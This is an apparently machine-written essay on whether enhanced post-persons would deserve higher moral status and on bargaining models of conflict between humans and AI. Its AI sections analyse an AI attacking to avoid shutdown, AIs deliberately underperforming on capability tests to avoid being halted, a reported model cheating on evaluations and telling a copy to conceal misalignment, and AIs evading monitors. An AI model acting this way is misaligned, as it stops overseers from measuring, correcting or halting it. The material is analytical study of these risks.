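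Neiders objects that Agar can't settle the matter just by defining a new kind of threshold, because the answer depends on which capacity makes someone a person. Suppose it is the capacity to have desires about one's desires, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want to smoke. Getting better at this doesn't seem to turn anyone into a different kind of being. Buchanan thinks the same about accountability. He says it is much easier to tell whether a being can respond to reasons at all than whether it responds well enough to deserve a higher rank.

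The philosopher David DeGrazia tries to describe beings who would deserve a higher moral status. He imagines that by 2145 some people have become consistently impartial, judge correctly under stress and hardly ever suffer from weakness of will. He thinks they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals. DeGrazia acknowledges in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012) that Buchanan wasn't persuaded.

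Even if Agar is right, no currently foreseeable enhancement would create a post-person. He assigns the same moral status across the whole observed range of human ability, so by his argument even a group with an average IQ of 160 would not have a higher status.

Buchanan's side also objects that persons are already inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for the general good, and that it is hard to see how any status could be higher. In Agar's account, Jeff McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept the sacrifice of a few power plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. So saving some number of innocent lives may justify killing one innocent person, while saving the same number might not justify killing a post-person. This shows that the idea of a higher status makes sense, but not that anyone would have it.

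### Could ordinary people recognise a higher status?

Agar thinks nobody should expect the description Buchanan asks for. He argues that properly understanding a form of reasoning means being able to do it. For example, someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, can write out its key steps. Anyone who properly understood the reasoning that set post-persons apart would therefore be a post-person, though perhaps not a very clever one. This would explain why no one can describe a higher moral status, but Agar admits that the absence of any such status would explain it too.

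He therefore looks for indirect evidence. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no obvious upper limit, so the range above humans is vast. Since there are three levels from rocks to humans, he thinks there are probably more above us. He considers this better evidence than people searching for alien intelligence have, since they know of only one inhabited planet.

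Three cases are very few, and another explanation also fits them. Michael Hauskeller, who rejects Agar's argument, says that people mostly use "moral status" as shorthand for a difference in capacities that seems morally relevant. A rock can't feel or think, so nobody can hurt it. An animal can suffer, and a person can also answer for what she does. Each step up adds a new kind of capacity, so we can infer little from them about a being that only has more of an existing one. Hauskeller concludes that we don't have sufficient grounds to expect radically enhanced people to have a higher status, and on the evidence so far he seems to be right.

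Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, suggests some capacities that might be new enough. Post-persons might be telepathic, live for hundreds of centuries or enjoy pleasures that people can't imagine. He adds that the threshold in Buchanan's test could rise. Adults don't treat children as full persons even though children can reason to some extent, and someone who lived for 100,000 years might think an ordinary adult couldn't hold a thought long enough to reason at all. This is a better case than one based on high intelligence, but the comparison with children supports at most letting post-persons make decisions for ordinary adults, as guardians do for children. It doesn't support killing ordinary adults for their organs, because adults may not do that to children.

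Agar would leave the question to beings with better minds, provided they were sincere. He believes that 0.999… equals 1 because better mathematicians do, though it still seems absurd to him. But anyone can check that claim. If *x* is 0.999…, then 10*x* is 9.999…, so 9*x* is 9 and *x* is 1. The mathematicians also gain nothing from the answer, whereas a posthuman who ruled that posthumans outrank everyone else would be judging his own case. In the 2007 letters by Hughes and Bostrom, Bostrom says that a judge with superior intelligence may still be morally corrupt. Ordinary people are biased too, since they would rather nobody outranked them.

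### A shared human essence

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist and critic of enhancement, bases human equality on a quality he calls "Factor X" rather than on degrees of ability. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he says this quality is unique to the human race and gives every member a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He warns that denying human dignity leads down "a very perilous path". Bostrom takes him to fear that if enhanced people arrived, infants, disabled people or the unenhanced might lose some of their current moral status, and liberal democracy would lose its principle of equal dignity. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* (Cherry and Fan, 2026) lists violations of human dignity among critics' objections to genetic enhancement.

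Basing moral status on a shared essence would protect people who might fail a test of ability. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, points out that most people would let a surgeon kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human, but nobody would suggest killing a human whose mental capacities were no higher than the chimpanzee's, even to save several others. McMahan thinks no one has shown how to reconcile these beliefs. Anyone who bases moral status on mental capacity faces this problem even if posthumans never exist.

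Some people would reply that potential matters, and that an infant counts because she will one day be able to reason. If so, an unenhanced adult who could take an enhancing drug might already have a post-person's status. But this argument is too broad, because it would also make a sheep a person as soon as engineers could give it a human mind.

Factor X avoids these difficulties only if it exists, and naming it isn't evidence that it does. Factor X could also work against unenhanced people. If status depends on species, posthumans who became a separate species could claim a Factor Y of their own, and each species could deny that the other's members were persons. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, says this is why transhumanists, who want people to become posthuman, oppose any species test for personhood.

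Porter describes a compromise by the philosopher Joseph Vukov, in which a being is a person if it belongs to a natural kind whose members normally have some advanced mental capacity. Under this view, a man with severe brain damage is still a person because humans normally can reason, and a posthuman could qualify in the same way. The word "advanced" is the weak point, because posthumans might not consider human reasoning advanced if the gap between them and humans were like the gap between humans and beetles, as Bostrom has suggested it might be.

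Bostrom replies to Fukuyama that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from those who already had it. He says Fukuyama seems to assume that the group with full moral status can change its members but not its size, and he sees no evidence for this.

The history is good evidence that enhanced people could join as equals. It does less to answer the fear that they would rank higher, because each of those groups asked only to be treated like everyone else. The aristocracy is a closer precedent, since its members did claim to stand above other people and lost that claim as the circle grew. But unlike aristocrats, posthumans would in fact be much more capable than the people they claimed to outrank.

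### What a higher status would permit

McMahan's exceptions to inviolability are for emergencies, which are rare. Agar worries more about what he calls "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice brings a large benefit instead of preventing a disaster. Humans routinely sacrifice animals for such benefits, in food production and medical research, but don't allow lethal experiments on other persons, however useful the results would be.

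Agar sees two possible reasons for this protection. Persons might have it because they can reason, in which case they would keep it after post-persons arrived. Or they might have it because nobody outranks them, in which case they would lose it. He favours the second explanation because people feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys, so higher beings seem free to use lower ones for their own benefit. But carrots, rabbits and monkeys also can't hold anyone accountable, so the examples fit both explanations equally well.

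The following case shows how these views differ. Ruth is 45 and unenhanced, and she will live another 40 years if she stays on the hospital's last ventilator. A posthuman will die unless he takes it from her, but would live another 400 years with it. In a second version, no posthuman is ill, but parts from Ruth's ventilator would slightly improve the sound at a concert for a million posthumans. None of these philosophers discusses Ruth, so the table applies their principles to her.

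| View | May one posthuman take the ventilator to survive? | May a million posthumans take it for the concert? |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan: personhood is a threshold | No | No |
| Fukuyama: all humans share an essence | No | No |
| McMahan: protection comes in degrees | Only if he counts for vastly more than she does | No |
| Agar: post-persons may sacrifice persons for significant benefits | Probably, if he is a post-person | Probably not, because the benefit is trivial |
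| Everyone has equal status and interests are added up | Yes, because he would lose ten times as many years | It depends on the total |

If protection comes in degrees, a somewhat higher status wouldn't entitle the posthuman to the ventilator. Suppose killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves a thousand persons, and a post-person counts for ten persons. Killing Ruth would then be justified to save a hundred post-persons, but not to save one, unless that one counted for a thousand persons. Agar considers the possibility that small differences in status would matter only in emergencies, but he expects the difference to be large because the gaps between rocks, animals and persons are large.

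If a doctor decides by adding up interests, the posthuman gets the ventilator because he has more to lose, even if his moral status is no higher. The same reasoning would let the doctor unplug a sixty-year-old to save a twenty-year-old, which few people would accept. But many would give an unused ventilator to the patient who would gain more years. A hospital that followed this rule would put posthumans first in nearly every queue, so unenhanced people could miss out on most scarce treatments while officially counting as equals.

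For the concert, let *N* be the number of listeners, *b* the benefit to each in minutes of life, and *w* the weight of a posthuman's interests compared with Ruth's. Ruth would lose 40 years, or about 21 million minutes, so adding up favours the concert if

$$wNb > 21{,}000{,}000$$

If a million listeners had the same status as Ruth, the better sound would have to be worth just over 21 minutes of life to each of them to justify taking her ventilator. If their interests counted ten times as much as hers, about two minutes would be enough. Higher status reduces the benefit each listener would need, but in both cases taking the ventilator could be justified only because small pleasures can add up to a reason for killing someone.

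Most people reject that kind of calculation when the victim is a person but seem to accept it for animals. McMahan says Americans slaughter billions of animals each year for a trivial difference in pleasure between meals with meat and meals without it. Posthumans who thought of Ruth as most people think of pigs might well take the ventilator for the concert.

### Would it be wrong to create post-persons?

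Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons, people enhanced to have a higher moral status than ordinary humans. He expects post-persons to use ordinary humans for medical research because the two would be closely related, as humans and monkeys are. Ordinary humans might not benefit from the results. Similarly, a doctor who put a rhesus monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for a Parkinson's treatment would face strong objections, even though monkeys had suffered to develop it. Post-persons would be especially needy, their needs would come before everyone else's, and nobody has a duty to create them. Agar thinks a moderate chance of very bad consequences is enough to make the risk wrong, as with climate change.

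In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but rejects this conclusion. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary persons only in justified ways. Humans don't treat monkeys that way, so the condition of monkeys today is poor evidence of how ordinary persons would fare. The right comparison is with a world in which humans never wronged an animal. Douglas says that animals in that world might be no worse off than in a world without humans, depending on how much compensation people owe them for justified harms.

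He also argues that good consequences for others could outweigh the harm to ordinary persons. In his example, an observer with godlike powers considers adding persons to a world that has animals but no persons. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. Post-persons might have even better lives. Existing people who became post-persons would also benefit, provided they remained the same individuals.

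In earlier work, he disputed Buchanan's doubt that post-persons would harm ordinary people. He thinks ordinary people might become less immune to permissible harm, but argues that this need not worsen the overall distribution of that immunity. For illustration, suppose ten people each have ten units of protection. Five become post-persons with 16 units, and the other five fall to eight. The average rises from 10 to 12, but someone who cares most about the worst-off would still consider this distribution worse. If all ten became post-persons, no one would be left with less protection.

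Douglas's observer makes a persuasive case, but ordinary people would be in the position of the animals, not the observer, except that they could vote on the proposal first. They could reasonably refuse a greater risk of being rightly killed, and the post-persons they declined to create would never exist to object. Their objection is strongest if only some people could enhance themselves and much weaker if everyone could.

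Buchanan says that if post-persons really deserved precedence, ordinary people might only be losing privileges they had never deserved. He also expects morally better beings to understand why people value running their own lives, and thinks they might solve many human problems.

### What posthumans would believe

Sparrow thinks the most important question in deciding whether to create post-persons is whether they would sacrifice ordinary humans, not whether they would be right to. People cause animals terrible suffering even though that suffering matters morally, and they exploit primates that have as good a claim to personhood as many humans do. He suspects that mistreating those of lower status may even be part of how a group marks itself as superior.

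Posthumans who falsely believed they had a higher moral status could still harm other people. Ruth would die even if the posthuman took her ventilator because of a mistaken theory. Even a group with a seven-point IQ advantage could convince itself that its members were post-persons. The forecast that posthumans will see other people as fit for slavery is about what posthumans will think, so it could still be true if every philosopher agreed with Buchanan.

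Even if enhanced people were right to believe they had a higher moral status, that belief would not have to lead them to harm others. DeGrazia's post-persons disagree about whether they outrank ordinary people. Some think persons and post-persons have the same status, and others think all sentient beings do. Even a post-person who was sure of his higher status could leave Ruth on her ventilator, just as a person can believe she outranks pigs and still refuse to eat them.

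These beings are unusually decent, though, because DeGrazia imagined them as impartial as well as clever. Buchanan warns of a transitional phase in which enhancement might make people dangerous before it has improved them morally enough to be safe. Parents and employers are most likely to pay for improvements in intelligence or memory, which don't make people fairer.

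## When do unequal parties fight instead of settling?

Posthumans who believed they outranked everyone else might never need to fight. They could demand what they wanted, and people who expected to lose a war would probably hand it over. War destroys things both sides would like to have, so even a selfish successor should prefer a surrender to a battle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they could agree on the likely result and settle without fighting. Recent work on conflict between humans and AI mostly starts from his answer.

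### The bargaining range

Suppose a successor and humans both want a prize worth 100, such as a year's output from the world's power stations. If they fight, the successor has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. On average, the successor gets 70 − 10 = 60 by fighting and humans get 30 − 10 = 20. Any settlement that gives the successor between 60 and 80 is therefore better than war for both. These settlements make up the bargaining range. If *p* is the successor's chance of winning and *c<sub>S</sub>* and *c<sub>H</sub>* are the two sides' costs, the successor's share *x* has to satisfy

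$$100p - c_S < x < 100p + c_H$$

The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 20 here. If the successor's chance of winning rose to 90%, the range would shift to between 80 and 100. Humans would get less, but both sides would have just as much reason to settle, so inequality alone doesn't cause war.

This result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide the prize. A successor that needed 90 for some project, and had no use for less, would rather fight for its 70% chance than accept the 80 that humans would offer. The two sides could instead draw lots with the same odds and avoid the losses of a war. Fearon mentions Mafia families that shared out construction contracts this way. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such deals exist even when nobody can divide the prize, and that the real difficulty is getting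 the loser to abide by them. An easily satisfied successor would be much less dangerous. If 5 gave it everything it wanted, it would rather have 5 for certain than a 70% chance of victory, and humans could keep 95.

### Disagreeing about who would win

Peace is harder to reach if the two sides disagree about their odds of winning. Suppose they have 100 to divide and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the successor puts its chance of winning at 70% and humans put theirs at 60%, the successor won't accept less than 60 and humans won't accept less than 50, so no division satisfies both. If humans put their chance at 45%, they would accept 35, which leaves a range of 5 for a settlement. In this model, war is unavoidable when the two estimates add up to more than 100% by a margin larger than the combined losses from fighting.

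Fearon explains why the two sides often fail when they try to share what they know about their strength. Each side gains by exaggerating, so neither can trust the other's claims. Showing how it would win might also ruin a side's plan. If a successor proved it could black out a city by pointing to a flaw in the power grid, engineers would probably fix the flaw within a week.

### When one side is getting stronger

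Two sides that agree about the odds can still fight if one is growing stronger. Suppose there are two periods with a prize of 100 in each. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps both prizes, and each side again loses 10 by fighting. Humans would have a 60% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to them.

If their chance of winning will drop to 5% in the next period, a war then would be worth 5 − 10 = −5 to them. They would rather accept nothing than fight, so the successor could take the whole second prize. The most they can get from peace is the whole first prize, which is 100, so they attack now. If their chance will drop only to 40%, a later war would be worth 30 to them, and the successor would have to leave them that much. They can then get up to 130 from peace, so they don't attack.

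The war at 5% leaves humans with 110 and the successor with 70, although peace would have given them 200 to share. Both would do better if humans took the first prize and 20 of the second, which would give humans 120 and the successor 80. The successor would gladly promise the 20, but it would have no reason to hand it over once it was stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it later.

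Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. Humans in this example could start the war even if they understood the successor's motives perfectly. People who oppose AI could reason the same way about the companies building it.

The example assumes that the stronger side sets the later terms. If humans could set them, they would get 15 of the second prize even with a 5% chance of winning, because the successor would get only 85 by fighting. Peace would then be worth 115 to them, so they wouldn't attack. If the two sides split the difference, though, humans would get about 7.5 of the second prize, too little to prevent the war.

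A longer future makes a sudden change more dangerous. With ten periods instead of two, fighting now at 60% is worth 590. If the chance then drops to 40%, peace can offer only 100 now and 350 later, so humans attack in a case where they would have kept the peace before. But if their chance of winning falls gradually, peace can survive a much larger decline:

| Period | Humans' chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer |
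|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 590 | 603 |
| 2 | 57% | 503 | 514 |
| 3 | 53% | 414 | 426 |
| 4 | 48% | 326 | 330 |
| 5 | 40% | 230 | 240 |
| 6 | 30% | 140 | 150 |
| 7 | 15% | 50 | 100 |

After the seventh period, humans have no chance of winning. They never attack, because in each period the successor can compensate them for the strength they are about to lose. This result fits Powell's finding that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that had seemed unrelated. It also means humans could go from a strong position to a hopeless one without ever having a good moment to fight.

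A successor could also keep the peace by limiting its own growth, since Fearon notes that a rising side can gain by giving up some of its new strength. In the two-period example, a successor that left humans a 25% chance of winning instead of 5% would have to give them 15 of the second prize. Humans could then get up to 115 from peace, and the successor would get at least 85 instead of the 70 it expects from war. This works only if humans can check the limit and the successor can't quietly remove it.

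### Striking first and standing guard

An advantage to whoever attacks first can cause a war even if neither side is getting stronger. Suppose the successor has a 70% chance of winning if it strikes first, but only 40% if humans do. The successor then needs at least 60 out of 100 to keep the peace and humans need at least 50, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace, but each does best by shooting the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because whoever is shot won't be alive to retaliate.

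Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself, because the European powers in 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks it mainly makes other problems worse by narrowing the bargaining range. An AI may resemble the gunslingers more than most states do, because its developers might be able to delete it in minutes, while a country usually survives a surprise attack. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that leading writers on AI risk have neglected the chance that an AI would attack deliberately because it saw humans as a threat to its existence. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down. Peace and war can both be stable outcomes, but once the AI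 gains by confronting humans, only war is stable. The AI would gain more from confrontation if it expected humans to attack.

Powell adds that two sides may fight because peace can also be expensive. Suppose there are ten periods, the odds stay at 60 to 40, and each side has to spend 3 per period on weapons to deter the other. That leaves 940 of the original 1,000 to share. If they fight at once, at a cost of 10 each, the winner no longer needs those weapons and the total is 980. No division of 940 can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

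Soares and Christiano's dispute over whether an AI would find it easier to kill people or to guard them depends on the same comparison. If guarding people is as easy as Christiano thinks, this reason for war matters mainly while the AI's lead is narrow.

### Peace without protection

If a successor becomes strong enough, there may be no war, because humans would have almost nothing to gain from one. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, humans have a 0.1% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would do only 0.01 of damage to the successor. The successor expects 99.9 − 0.01 = 99.89 from fighting, so humans can get at most 0.11 in a settlement. If the war would do more than 0.1 of damage to humans, they would accept nothing rather than fight.

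How bad this would be depends on the prize. A share of 0.11% of the Sun's light would be more than two million times what reaches Earth. The same share of Earth's land would be about the size of Tunisia, and eight billion people would have to live there at a density of almost 50,000 per square kilometre. Humans could get at most this share, and a successor that bargained hard would leave them less.

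Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, compares peace with life before AI instead of comparing it with war. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for humans that may be much less than they have now. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without human help, and *γ* the fraction of that output that humans could make it lose in a conflict. Let *x<sub>h</sub>* be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about humans would leave them that share only if

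$$(1-\theta) + \gamma > x_h$$

Suppose humans need 10% of an AI's output. If the AI would lose 30% without their help, it would still gain by giving them 10%, though if it bargained hard it might give them only enough to keep them working. Once it would lose just 5% without their help and another 3% in a conflict, the total of 8% is less than humans need, so it would rather let the talks fail. The loss from conflict would probably also shrink as the AI's output grew. Sabotage that destroys 3 units of output takes 3% from an AI that produces 100 units, but only 0.03% from one that produces 10,000.

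Failed talks don't have to harm humans. Mohseni accepts that humans would keep what they had if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI with open-ended goals would have little reason to disengage in this way.

When an AI no longer needs or fears humans, only its concern for them can protect them. Mohseni calculates a minimum for *α*, the weight it must give to human welfare compared with its own goals:

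$$\alpha \geq \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + 0.63}$$

Here *κ* is what the AI could achieve for its own goals with all the resources, and 0.63 is human welfare before AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. If humans need 10% of resources, the AI has to give their welfare a weight of at least 14% when *κ* is 1 and 94% when *κ* is 100.

This could be compatible with Christiano's claim that a tiny preference could be enough, though the two seem to contradict each other directly. It depends on how quickly human needs shrink compared with the AI's uses for the same resources. If humans needed only a billionth of the resources, the AI with a *κ* of 100 would need a weight of about one part in six million. Mohseni points out that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only so far. Even the whole Earth would be a very small share of the resources for an AI that could reach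 other stars, but not for one still competing for land here. Mohseni also says that the exact weights mean little, since they depend on the units chosen for each side's welfare.

### Goldstein's case for expecting war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal on AI rights, applies Fearon's model to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals. He argues that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong in this case. He excludes dramatically stronger AIs because they would lose as little by fighting humans as a person loses by stepping on an anthill.

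Goldstein expects the two sides to misjudge each other badly. Nobody knows how to infer an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Biological weapons may be useless against machines, and developers can't read a system's plans from its inner workings. He thinks the two sides would analyse the evidence differently and try to bluff each other, though he recognises that they could be uncertain and still agree on the odds. He also thinks many humans would refuse to believe an AI could be a serious opponent. In the earlier example, people who were certain of victory would demand at least 90 out of 100.

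Tests in 2026 support his view that measurement is difficult. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. Still, it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals, so its overall judgement was less uncertain than the range on this one test. All three figures also measure software work, so they are very weak evidence of who would win a war.

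The evidence on opacity is more mixed. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, which is more than a government usually sees of a rival's thinking. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught the model misbehaving, including attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that such problems were visible. But it warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to evade detection, and that checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

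Goldstein recommends better measurement, which would help if humans were overconfident but could also start a war. Humans in the two-period example would keep the peace if they wrongly expected their chance of winning to fall to 40%, but they would attack if an accurate test showed that it would fall to 5%. Powell thinks something similar happened before the Second World War, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

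An AI that understood this would have reason to do badly on the test. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any highly capable AI they discovered, and such AIs aren't too common, every highly capable AI could gain by hiding its ability. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI, and evaluators would catch it hiding 30% of the time. Hiding then has an expected value of 70, so it is worthwhile if its drawbacks for the AI add up to less than that. Even an AI that wishes humans well could gain by hiding if it values continuing, so discovering the deception wouldn't prove that the AI was hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

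Goldstein's argument about power shifts is his strongest. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may increasingly help build better versions of themselves. If those gains arrive faster than the two sides can renegotiate, humans are in the position of someone whose chance of winning will drop from 60% to 5% overnight. Some of the terms they might bargain over would also change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI, while any limited right to improve itself would strengthen it.

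Goldstein's argument about limits on fighting is less convincing. Countries at war have often spared civilians or stopped at a river because each expected the other to do the same. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling in calling these obvious limits "focal points", and worries that an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return. In his model, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit their fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should limit its fighting only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will.

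Fearon discusses a similar game, in which each side would attack only if it expected the other to, and thinks the two sides could easily solve it by talking. Humans and an AI could likewise agree to spare hospitals and a named list of data centres, even if they had nothing in common. Goldstein suggests something close to this, borrowing Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a price list, so that an AI would know which computing cluster it would lose if it attacked a particular city. It would be harder to ensure that the AI still has something to lose later in the war.

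Goldstein would also cap the growth of AI capabilities, separate civilian from military AIs and perhaps give AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He suggests giving them rights and a part in democratic politics, since democracies rarely fight each other. A cap most directly addresses the commitment problem because it slows the shift in power, but humans would have to impose it before the AI could refuse. Democratic participation is riskier if AIs can copy themselves, because a few systems could become a majority of voters within a week unless the law counted each system and its copies as one voter.

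These arguments don't establish how likely war is, and Goldstein doesn't estimate it. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein's model is more useful for identifying changes that would make war more likely than for predicting whether one will happen.

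### Could AIs make better promises than states?

The successor in the two-period example needed to prove that it would later hand over 20. A government can't prove this about itself, but an AI might be able to, because others could read its code. That would remove the commitment problem in the case where Goldstein fears it most.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies players who choose programs that can read each other. One of these programs, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In Salib and Goldstein's game without AI rights, two CliqueBots would not attack each other, and each player would get 3,000. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000, but if one player switched to an attacking program, the other's CliqueBot would detect the different code and attack too. Both would then get 1,000, so neither player gains by switching.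 More flexible programs cooperate when they can prove that the other program will, and no opponent can exploit them.

Present AI systems are a long way from this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the early programs brittle because they rely on exact matches, so one extra space in the code could start a war. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the approach also struggles when nobody can fully inspect the code, or when someone can change it after the inspection. Both problems apply to neural networks, because nobody can reliably work out a network's behaviour from its billions of numbers, and its developers may retrain it later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns preventive war between countries, says that verifying claims about AI systems still involves unsolved technical problems. A good reputation may not make an AI agent's promises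 credible either. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and end AI agents at will, so the agents' promises may be only cheap talk.

Being better able to make binding commitments can even cause conflict. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AIs, Alice and Bob, can bind themselves before they negotiate. If Alice commits to taking at least 50% and Bob to taking 70%, neither can back down, and the talks fail even though both understand the situation perfectly. They could avoid this with conditional commitments, such as a promise to accept less if the other side does too. But each has reason to commit early to a high demand and hope that the other will adjust.

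A reader of that model suggests a penalty for incompatible demands that hurts both sides without ruining them. If both AIs insist on 51%, each destroys a little of what the other has, in proportion to how far it falls short of its own target. Each ends up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the prize instead of fighting over all of it. This would be a large improvement if both had adopted the rule before making their demands.

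Greater intelligence won't necessarily help the parties settle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that bargaining often fails because the parties have reasons to hide information, rather than because they lack ability. A cleverer AI may be better at bluffing as well as at finding a fair deal.

Human promises would be no more reliable than they are now, and humans have no code that an AI could inspect. An AI that opened its own code to inspection or limited its growth would be trusting humans not to use the advantage to shut it down. Any device that binds the AI must also keep working after the AI has become better at finding loopholes than the device's designers. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while humans can still halt the transition, because humans would later have to negotiate for them from a weaker position.

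### When the parties aren't like states

Fearon's model treats each side as a single actor with settled aims, but a population of AIs might have no government that could sign a treaty. Goldstein replies that they could fight without one, by pooling money, organising strikes or waging a guerrilla war inside existing countries, as human rebels do. He is right about fighting, but the lack of a government would make peace harder to reach, because a deal with one AI system wouldn't bind its rivals or the version that replaced it next year. His proposal to build AIs with very different designs, so that they struggle to coordinate against humans, could make this worse, because they would also struggle to keep a promise together.

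Even if most AIs kept their promises, the others might outgrow them. In Mohseni's model, AIs that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Suppose cooperative AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans, and monitors catch half of the uncooperative ones. If the monitors confiscate 15% of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is 7.5%. That is less than the 10% cooperative AIs give up, so the uncooperative AIs take over. If the monitors confiscate 40%, the average penalty is 20% and cooperation survives. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, this protection works only while fewer than half of them are uncooperative.

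Humans wouldn't be a single party either. Suppose an AI can't function without chips that either of two countries can make. It can make the countries compete until neither gets more than it would have had without a deal. If one country controlled the whole supply, it could demand a high price, but it might keep the proceeds. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group with this kind of control stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else has to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

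## Would enhanced and unenhanced humans attack each other?

Enhanced and unenhanced people would start as citizens of the same countries, and often as members of the same families. Before they could fight a war, they would have to split into two opposing sides, which bargaining models assume already exist. Annas and colleagues expected this split, with posthumans ready to enslave or kill ordinary humans and ordinary humans tempted to strike first. They called this a "predictable potential for genocide" and wanted their treaty to prevent it.

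Their argument depends on five premises:

1. Scientists will eventually manage to engineer "better" children.
2. These children and their descendants will form a new species or subspecies.
3. Its members will look down on everyone else, and some will be willing to enslave or kill them.
4. Nothing will stop them, or ordinary humans will expect this and attack first.
5. An international ban is the right way to prevent it.

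Annas and colleagues don't defend the fourth premise separately, but their argument needs it because contempt doesn't always lead to killing. If each of the first four premises has a 50% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance of all four is about 6%. That is too low to call genocide "predictable", but most people would give up a great deal to avoid a 6% chance of it. Bostrom replied in 2005 that a war between humans and posthumans is not the most likely scenario. Even if he is right, the danger could still be serious.

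An attack by ordinary humans would take less than an attack by posthumans, because ordinary humans would only have to believe that posthumans despised them, even if it wasn't true. A frightened government could act on that belief while the first enhanced children were still at school.

### What the treaty would ban

Annas and colleagues argue that a ban in one country would fail because scientists could move their laboratories to another. They also think anyone who wants to alter the species should have to show that the benefits are likely to outweigh the harm. Their draft treaty would require every member country to outlaw reproductive cloning and starting a pregnancy with an embryo, egg or sperm that carries a deliberate inheritable change. No country could join with reservations, so one that wanted to let parents remove the gene for Huntington's disease would have to stay out.

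This ban fits a fear of new species much better than a fear of unequal abilities. It doesn't cover embryo selection, because that doesn't alter the embryos, and it doesn't cover drugs, implants or emulated minds. A couple could not legally edit an embryo to prevent cystic fibrosis, but an adult could get an implant that made her ten times as productive as her neighbours. The ban allows implants even though they could open a large gap in abilities much faster than genes could.

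Governments have struggled to agree even on narrower rules. France and Germany proposed a treaty against human cloning, but in November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks until late 2005, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Some regional law already exists. *Heritable human genome editing* cites Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty that limits changes to the genome.

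### Can law restrain the stronger group?

Bostrom relies first on the laws and institutions that already protect weaker citizens from stronger ones, though not against anyone able to take over the planet. His argument assumes that enhanced people wouldn't come to control those institutions, but they could do so legally. If one person in ten had a 15-point enhancement, enhanced people would make up about 65% of everyone with an IQ above 145. Plenty of judges and generals score lower than that, but if a country chose them by competitive examination, after a generation most of them might be enhanced.

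Control of the courts and the army wouldn't by itself make enhanced people dangerous. Senior officials today are probably cleverer than average, and they don't enslave less clever people. They have less clever relatives, they answer to voters, and they don't think of clever people as a group with its own interests. So Bostrom's argument about law is convincing only if enhanced people don't come to think of themselves as a separate group.

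### The tallest nine-tenths

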